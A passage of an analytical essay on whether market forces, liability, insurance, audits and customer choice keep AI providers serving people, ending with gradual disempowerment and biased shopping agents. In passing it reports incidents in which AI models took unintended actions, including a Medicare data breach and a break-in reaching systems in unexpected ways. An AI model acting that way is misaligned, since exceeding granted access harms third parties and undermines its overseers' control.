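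A rare disaster can also cost more than the company that causes it is worth. Suppose the 50 million in yearly harm is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs 50 billion, and Alder is worth 5 billion. Alder can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is 5 million a year. That is less than the 6 million the monitoring system costs, so full legal liability would not change Alder's decision.

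Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. An insurer that had to cover the whole 50 billion would charge Alder at least 50 million a year without the monitoring system and much less with it. The insurer has to be able to check that Alder uses the system. Otherwise companies with and without it would pay the same premium, and Alder would save money by leaving it out. The insurer must also be able to pay claims. Insurers normally can because they spread many separate losses over many clients, but a disaster like Pinter's common loss would strike all the clients at once. No insurer could cover extinction, so the only useful rules for that risk are those that apply before the harm occurs.

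### Proposals before Congress

Several American proposals would make developers liable. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* describes the AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025. The Act would treat AI systems as products, so individuals and attorneys general could sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. It would also void contract terms that waive users' rights. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) analyses a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that combines negligence and strict liability and covers financial and psychological harm as well as injury. It is less clear how product law would treat a model that its developer was still testing and had not yet sold.

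The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the Medicare case. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. OpenAI used almost the same words about the breach, saying its models "took actions we did not intend". The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

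Hashim and colleagues compare it with two other bills that would also let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for testing. None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect states may act sooner.

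Whether a bill would cover harm to outsiders depends on its details. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents within 15 days and fine them up to 2 million dollars a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, and the Medicare breach happened during an internal evaluation, so the bill might not cover either. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A break-in like the one in Australia falls far below that threshold.

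### Auditors by the end of December

Outside audits are likely to arrive before any of these laws. On 3 December 2026 the White House met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had signed a voluntary accord with the administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The Australian incident involved this kind of access.

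An audit doesn't create a price by itself. If an auditor reports that Alder has no monitoring system and nobody acts on the report, Alder still saves 6 million a year. The report costs Alder money when, for example, an insurer raises the premium, a court treats the gap as negligence, or a regulator blocks the next release. A voluntary audit also depends heavily on what the company lets the auditor see. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

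It is hard for an evaluator to stay independent of a company that pays it. Anthropic's draft bill would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. But an evaluator with a fixed fee still wants the same contract next year, and a company that chooses its own evaluator can choose a more agreeable one. The evaluator then has the same incentive as Prendergast's yes-men. A regulator could assign evaluators at random and pay them from a levy on all the companies, so that a harsh report wouldn't lose the evaluator future work.

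## Who the customers are and whether they can leave

The sixth premise of the market argument is that humans remain the paying customers and can switch to another provider. An AI provider has a reason to please whoever pays for its system, who may not be the person who uses it, just as an evaluator who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the company that pays for the audit.

### The user, the payer and the person affected

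Suppose three people use the same AI assistant. A freelance translator pays 20 dollars a month for it and can cancel if it starts to misread contracts, so the provider risks losing that fee if it serves the translator badly. A call-centre worker uses a version that his employer chose, which suggests replies to callers and reports his pace to his manager. If the assistant is accurate but exhausting to use, the employer may still be happy with it. The worker can complain or look for another job, but he can't cancel his employer's subscription. A student uses the free version, which is funded by advertisers. She can leave whenever she likes, but the provider then loses only what advertisers would have paid to reach her.

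The assistant also affects the callers, who neither use it nor pay for it.

Workers have some influence over what employers buy. *AI is testing the oldest debate in business* (Hoffman, 2026) describes a strategy, once used by Microsoft, of making a product so popular with individuals that companies have to buy it because their staff already use it. An employer may also drop an assistant that nobody uses. Workers have the least influence when they are required to use the product, or when the feature they dislike is the one their employer is paying for.

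### Where the money comes from

OpenAI used to depend mainly on people like the translator. In October 2024, consumer subscriptions brought in 75% of its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Subscriptions Account for 75% of OpenAI’s Revenue* (2024). Business customers' share grew from about 20% in 2024 to 40% in April 2026, OpenAI's finance chief told the Associated Press (WTOP News, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI shifts its focus to business users amid Anthropic pressure*, 2026). By November, business customers made up the majority of sales, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (CNA, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*, 2026).

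Anthropic has always sold mostly to businesses. Customers who spent at least 100,000 dollars a year provided 74% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*, 2026). Five customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, 2026). That averages roughly 1.7 billion dollars each, about as much as nine million people would pay for 20-dollar monthly plans over the same period.

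This shift both strengthens and weakens the market argument. Large buyers can measure quality that no single user can see, so their approval is better evidence that the product works. But they approve of what benefits the firm, and the call-centre worker's exhaustion may not appear in the figures they look at.

Most users pay nothing. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). In a December 2026 memo, Brockman told staff to judge projects by near-term revenue and not by "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue" (Constantin, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, 2026). For the student, that second step is a subscription or an advertisement.

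### Advertising in the conversation

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, although Sam Altman had once warned of a dystopian future in which the chatbot tells people what to buy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*, labelled advertisements appear below an answer when a product matches the conversation. OpenAI says they don't influence the answer or give advertisers access to conversations, and it excluded sensitive topics such as health and politics. The advertisements also appear in Go, a subscription that costs 8 dollars a month, so OpenAI serves advertisers even when it serves some paying users.

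ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. By 21 October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and the service covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Annualised advertising revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, passed 1 billion dollars in August and reached 3 billion by early December. OpenAI's total was about 50 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

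Advertising revenue of 3 billion dollars a year is less than 3 dollars for each of about 1.1 billion non-paying users. A Go subscriber pays 96 dollars a year, so raising a free user's chance of subscribing by three percentage points is worth about as much as showing them advertisements for a year. For now, OpenAI therefore has a good financial reason to please free users as potential subscribers, but that reason will weaken if advertising revenue per user keeps rising.

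Advertisers pay only if people keep coming back, so even a provider funded entirely by advertising would need users' approval. Problems arise when the user and the advertiser want different things. Suppose the student asks why her laptop is slow. The best answer may be to delete one program, which is free, while a longer conversation about new laptops would give manufacturers several chances to advertise. A provider could keep every advertisement out of its answers and still train the assistant to suggest that longer conversation. The student couldn't tell, because she would never see the answer she would otherwise have received.

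Google's plans show how quickly such policies can change. In January, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, said there were no plans for advertising in the Gemini chatbot (Dergarabedian, 2026, *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*). By December, the company was looking for an executive to design this advertising. The job includes developing software that recognises, over several exchanges, what a person might want to buy, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*. Google has not announced a launch date, and Gemini's privacy notice says that, under the default settings, chats don't determine which advertisements users see.

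In March, Google showed no advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, to people who had connected their personal apps. In October it began testing them, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence* reports. Summaries and inferences drawn from those apps may now help select the advertisements. Google says sponsored products in AI Mode get more clicks than unsponsored ones, according to Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%*. This may be because the advertisements are useful, or only because people click on what they see first.

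Anthropic has promised in *Claude is a space to think* to keep its chatbot free of advertising so that it acts "unambiguously in our users' interests". The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic's money comes mainly from businesses that pay by usage. But charging by usage rewards long answers. Anthropic could also reverse its promise, although doing so would be more embarrassing because the promise was public.

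### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that dissatisfied customers can put pressure on a firm by leaving (*exit*) or complaining (*voice*). The translator can do both. The call-centre worker can do little except complain, and the student can leave, but the provider loses very little if that happens.

Hirschman saw that exit (customers leaving) can weaken voice (customers complaining). Nigeria's state railway stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries, because the customers most likely to press for improvements left. The railway could draw on public money, so losing their custom did it little harm. Something similar could happen with AI if programmers who can spot insecure code move to a better assistant and leave behind the shopkeepers who can't. The provider would then lose most of its useful complaints, along with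 some revenue.

Exit also has little effect if firms exchange unhappy customers. Suppose two providers each lose 5 million users a year over the same fault, and each gains the other's 5 million. Their revenue stays level, and neither has much reason to fix the fault.

Customers have few leading providers to choose from. Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, counted five serious American competitors: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. These companies are also not fully independent of one another. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through the cloud services of Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it, so a business that leaves Gemini for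 Claude may still be paying Google.

Customers can also leave for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of these lag some months behind the best closed models, but that matters little for many tasks. A provider can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Few people own a computer that can run the largest open models, but many firms can host the same model and compete on price.

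Barnett conceded that economies of scale could leave a few firms dominating AI. Suppose it costs 6 billion dollars a year to train competitive models. A provider with 100 million paying customers has to recover 60 dollars a year from each, while one with 10 million has to recover 600. The smaller firm must charge more, offer a worse model or find investors to cover its losses. Hoffman expects one winner in consumer markets, as in search engines, but sees room for many among firms that sell to businesses.

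Business buyers seem able to switch providers. At the start of 2026, Anthropic received three quarters of what about 120,000 companies spent on its tools and OpenAI's. By September the split was roughly even, according to an analysis by OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers' models, cited in Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. OpenAI had released better models and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), cut its prices aggressively. Some of the change may be new spending rather than customers leaving Anthropic, and if the companies are OpenRouter's own clients, they can switch more easily than most. Muppidi and Hirsch also report that many of Anthropic's customers have no long contract and could cut their spending at any time.

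Private users face different obstacles. An assistant that remembers a person's projects, family and preferred tone gives better answers, but a person who switches has to start again. Connections to other services also make switching harder. By September 2026, Google had named 27 partners whose apps work with Gemini, including Adobe and the credit agency Experian (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini gains 14 third-party apps including Experian and Adobe*). Attachment can matter too. Users protested over GPT-4o partly because no rival sold the personality they missed.

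If switching takes time and trouble worth *S* dollars to a person, and they expect to use an assistant for *T* more months, they will put up with a product that is worse than its rival by up to *S*/*T* dollars a month. Suppose moving her glossaries and settings would take the translator 60 dollars' worth of work. If she expects to use an assistant for another year, her provider can be up to 5 dollars a month worse than a rival before she leaves. If the provider has stored so much about her work that moving would take 240 dollars' worth, that margin rises to 20 dollars a month. The provider gained this margin by building a feature she likes, so she may never have noticed that she was becoming locked in. A rule that let her take her stored data to a rival in a usable form would reduce *S* without deleting anything the assistant has stored.

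### Institutions that no longer need people

Customers who leave put pressure on a company only if it needs their money. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove institutions' need for people throughout society, without any sudden takeover. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. People influence these institutions explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the institutions run on human work and thought.

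In the economy, the two kinds of influence support each other. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. In Kulveit and colleagues' example, farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because they do useful work themselves. If machines did that work more cheaply, wages would shrink, and so would the spending from which firms learn what people want.

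Competition would push firms to hand decisions to AI, because a firm that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide faster. People would also have less reason to train for jobs that machines might soon do, which would make the machines harder to do without. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits depends less on its citizens' work and has less reason to represent them.

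Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

This is a forecast, and the figures cited for it don't yet show the decline. Labour's share of US output has been stable for over a century. Most rich countries also pay pensions to people who will never work again, which shows that institutions don't serve only people whose work they need. But pensioners vote, and younger workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw them, so pensions are weak evidence about a society in which hardly anyone works.

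### When people's share of revenue falls from 90% to 20%

The effect on a single company is easy to calculate. Suppose a company has revenue *R*, people supply a share *s* of it, and machine customers supply the rest. A machine customer here is an AI system that buys things for its own operations or for other machines. An improvement that raises people's spending by a fraction *g* and costs *c* brings the company

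*gsR* − *c*.

Let *R* be $1,000 million, *g* be 5% and *c* be $20 million. The table shows the company's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, from this improvement and from two alternatives.

| | People supply 90% | People supply 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the product for people | 25 | −10 |
| Improve it equally for machine customers, at the same cost | −15 | 20 |
| Make a free change that raises machine customers' spending by 5% and lowers people's by 5% | −40 | 30 |

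When people supply 90% of revenue, each dollar spent on pleasing them brings in 2.25 dollars. At 20%, it brings in 50 cents. The spending loses money when their share falls below 40%. The last row is more worrying because the company profits from making its product worse for people, even if its managers' attitude to people hasn't changed.

The result is different if people's share falls only because machine customers add new revenue. Suppose people still spend 900 million, but total revenue has grown to 4,500 million. Their share is again 20%, but the improvement still brings in 45 million and costs 20 million, so a company with enough staff and computing power would make the improvement. If it ignored its human customers, a rival could earn good money by serving them.

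The human share of revenue matters again when computing power is scarce. The same improvement for machine customers would now bring in 180 million, so if the company has only enough computing power for one project, it will choose that one. If demand from machine customers also raises the cost of a project from 20 to 50 million, improving the product for people is no longer profitable, even for a specialist rival with the same 900 million of human revenue. Relative disempowerment can become absolute in this way.

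OpenAI's move towards business customers is a mild example, although people run those businesses. The company expected sales of $3.7 billion in 2024, so consumer subscriptions, at 75% of sales, were worth about $2.8 billion. If consumers supply, say, 40% of today's annualised $50 billion, they spend about $20 billion, seven times as much, although their share has nearly halved. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to keep serving them. But it dropped its video app Sora in 2026, and its finance chief said that the next model, aimed at professional work, needed enough computing power.

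### Can ownership and transfers keep people as buyers?

People without wages could still be customers if they had income from shares, government transfers or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Kulveit and colleagues mention all three, and Moravec relied on voters to tax the robot companies and share out the proceeds.

Ownership is the strongest part of this reply. A machine's purchases often ultimately serve a person. An AI logistics firm may buy chips from an AI chip maker so that it can deliver somebody's coffee. If people own both firms, they can spend the profits. A company that gets 80% of its revenue from machine customers may then depend on human demand almost as much as before, though less directly.

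The chain can also end elsewhere. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people spend 70 of them. After automation it produces 1,000, but the AI managers who run people's investments put nine tenths of it into more machines. People now spend 100 units, 43% more than before, but they direct only a tenth of what the economy makes. This does little harm if the owners can tell their managers to stop reinvesting and pay out the money. It is much worse if the owners no longer understand the accounts, or if a manager that stopped reinvesting would lose out to competitors. The harm therefore depends on whether people control their assets, which owning shares doesn't guarantee.

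Ownership also leaves out people without assets, who would depend on transfers. Workers can refuse to work, but people living on a basic income have to rely on the government's willingness to keep paying it. Oil states have faced a similar problem, because their governments can live on oil revenue without needing much from their citizens. Norway uses its oil wealth for public benefit, but it was already an established democracy when it found the oil. This suggests that people would do best to secure shares and legal rights to transfers while employers and governments still need their work. Even then, each country would face Moravec's difficulty that heavily taxed companies can move abroad.

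### Selling to an agent

Even if people still have the money, they may let AI agents decide how to spend it. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) examines markets in which AI agents search, negotiate and pay on people's behalf. People want these agents only for their results, such as a list of gas grill prices. They will use an agent if it chooses better than they would, or if it saves them a lot of effort and chooses about as well or slightly worse.

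A good agent would fix several weaknesses in the market argument. It can read every review, compare thousands of products and keep checking a service after buying it. Someone who buys a house once a decade could draw on experience from millions of sales, so sellers would find it harder to hide poor quality. An agent could also do the tedious work of moving a person's data to a rival assistant.

The agent has to be capable, know what its user wants and act on it faithfully. Knowing what the user wants is easier in some tasks than in others. A person selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about light, parks and room sizes without having put this into words. In one study that Shahidi and colleagues describe, people wrote down which online tasks they liked, and a language model ranked new tasks for them. The model could reasonably infer that someone who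 refuses to record audio would also refuse to record video. Better models will misinterpret users less often, but they can't fully make up for what a user is unable to express.

Once agents choose, sellers have to win the agent's approval. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated what happens if the agent has predictable biases. In the model, a product's appeal to the agent is

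*Uᵢ* = *αqᵢ* − *βpᵢ* + *Bᵢ*,

where *qᵢ* is quality, *pᵢ* is price, and *α* and *β* are the weights the agent gives them. *Bᵢ* collects the effects of bias, such as a preference for products at the top of a list. The agent chooses each product with a probability proportional to exp(*Uᵢ*).

Suppose a shopping agent is choosing between two products. Product A is better value than product B by 0.2 points, and being at the top of the list adds 1.6 points to a product's score. That ratio is in line with tests of real shopping agents that Affonso cites. Without the bias towards the top of the list, the agent would pick B 45% of the time. If B's seller pays for the top place, that rises to 80%. People have such biases too, but theirs vary from person to person, while copies of one agent all have the same bias.

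Affonso's simulation had six sellers and a shopping platform that decided how to rank them. The sellers and the platform never communicated, and each learned by trial and error which tactics were profitable. Buyers' surplus, meaning quality minus price, was 37.1% lower than in a market that ranked products by quality and had no manipulation. When only the sellers learned and the platform kept ranking by quality, buyers were 9.6% better off, because the better sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on persuasive descriptions. In a further test, sellers' tactics did serious harm only when the platform ranked products purely by what sellers paid.

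The simulation leaves out most of what buyers could do about this. Its agent never learns, and no buyer moves to another agent or platform. The largest bias looks easy to reduce. If the agent read the list in random order, it would pick B about 47% of the time in the two-product example, close to the unbiased 45%.

Whether a provider makes that repair may depend on who pays for the agent. If buyers pay a subscription, the provider gains from better purchases, as long as buyers notice them. If sellers pay for prominence, the repair removes the advantage they are paying for. Buyers can roughly test an agent by giving it the same list of products several times, in a different order each time. If it keeps recommending whichever product comes first, it is a poor judge of what to buy.
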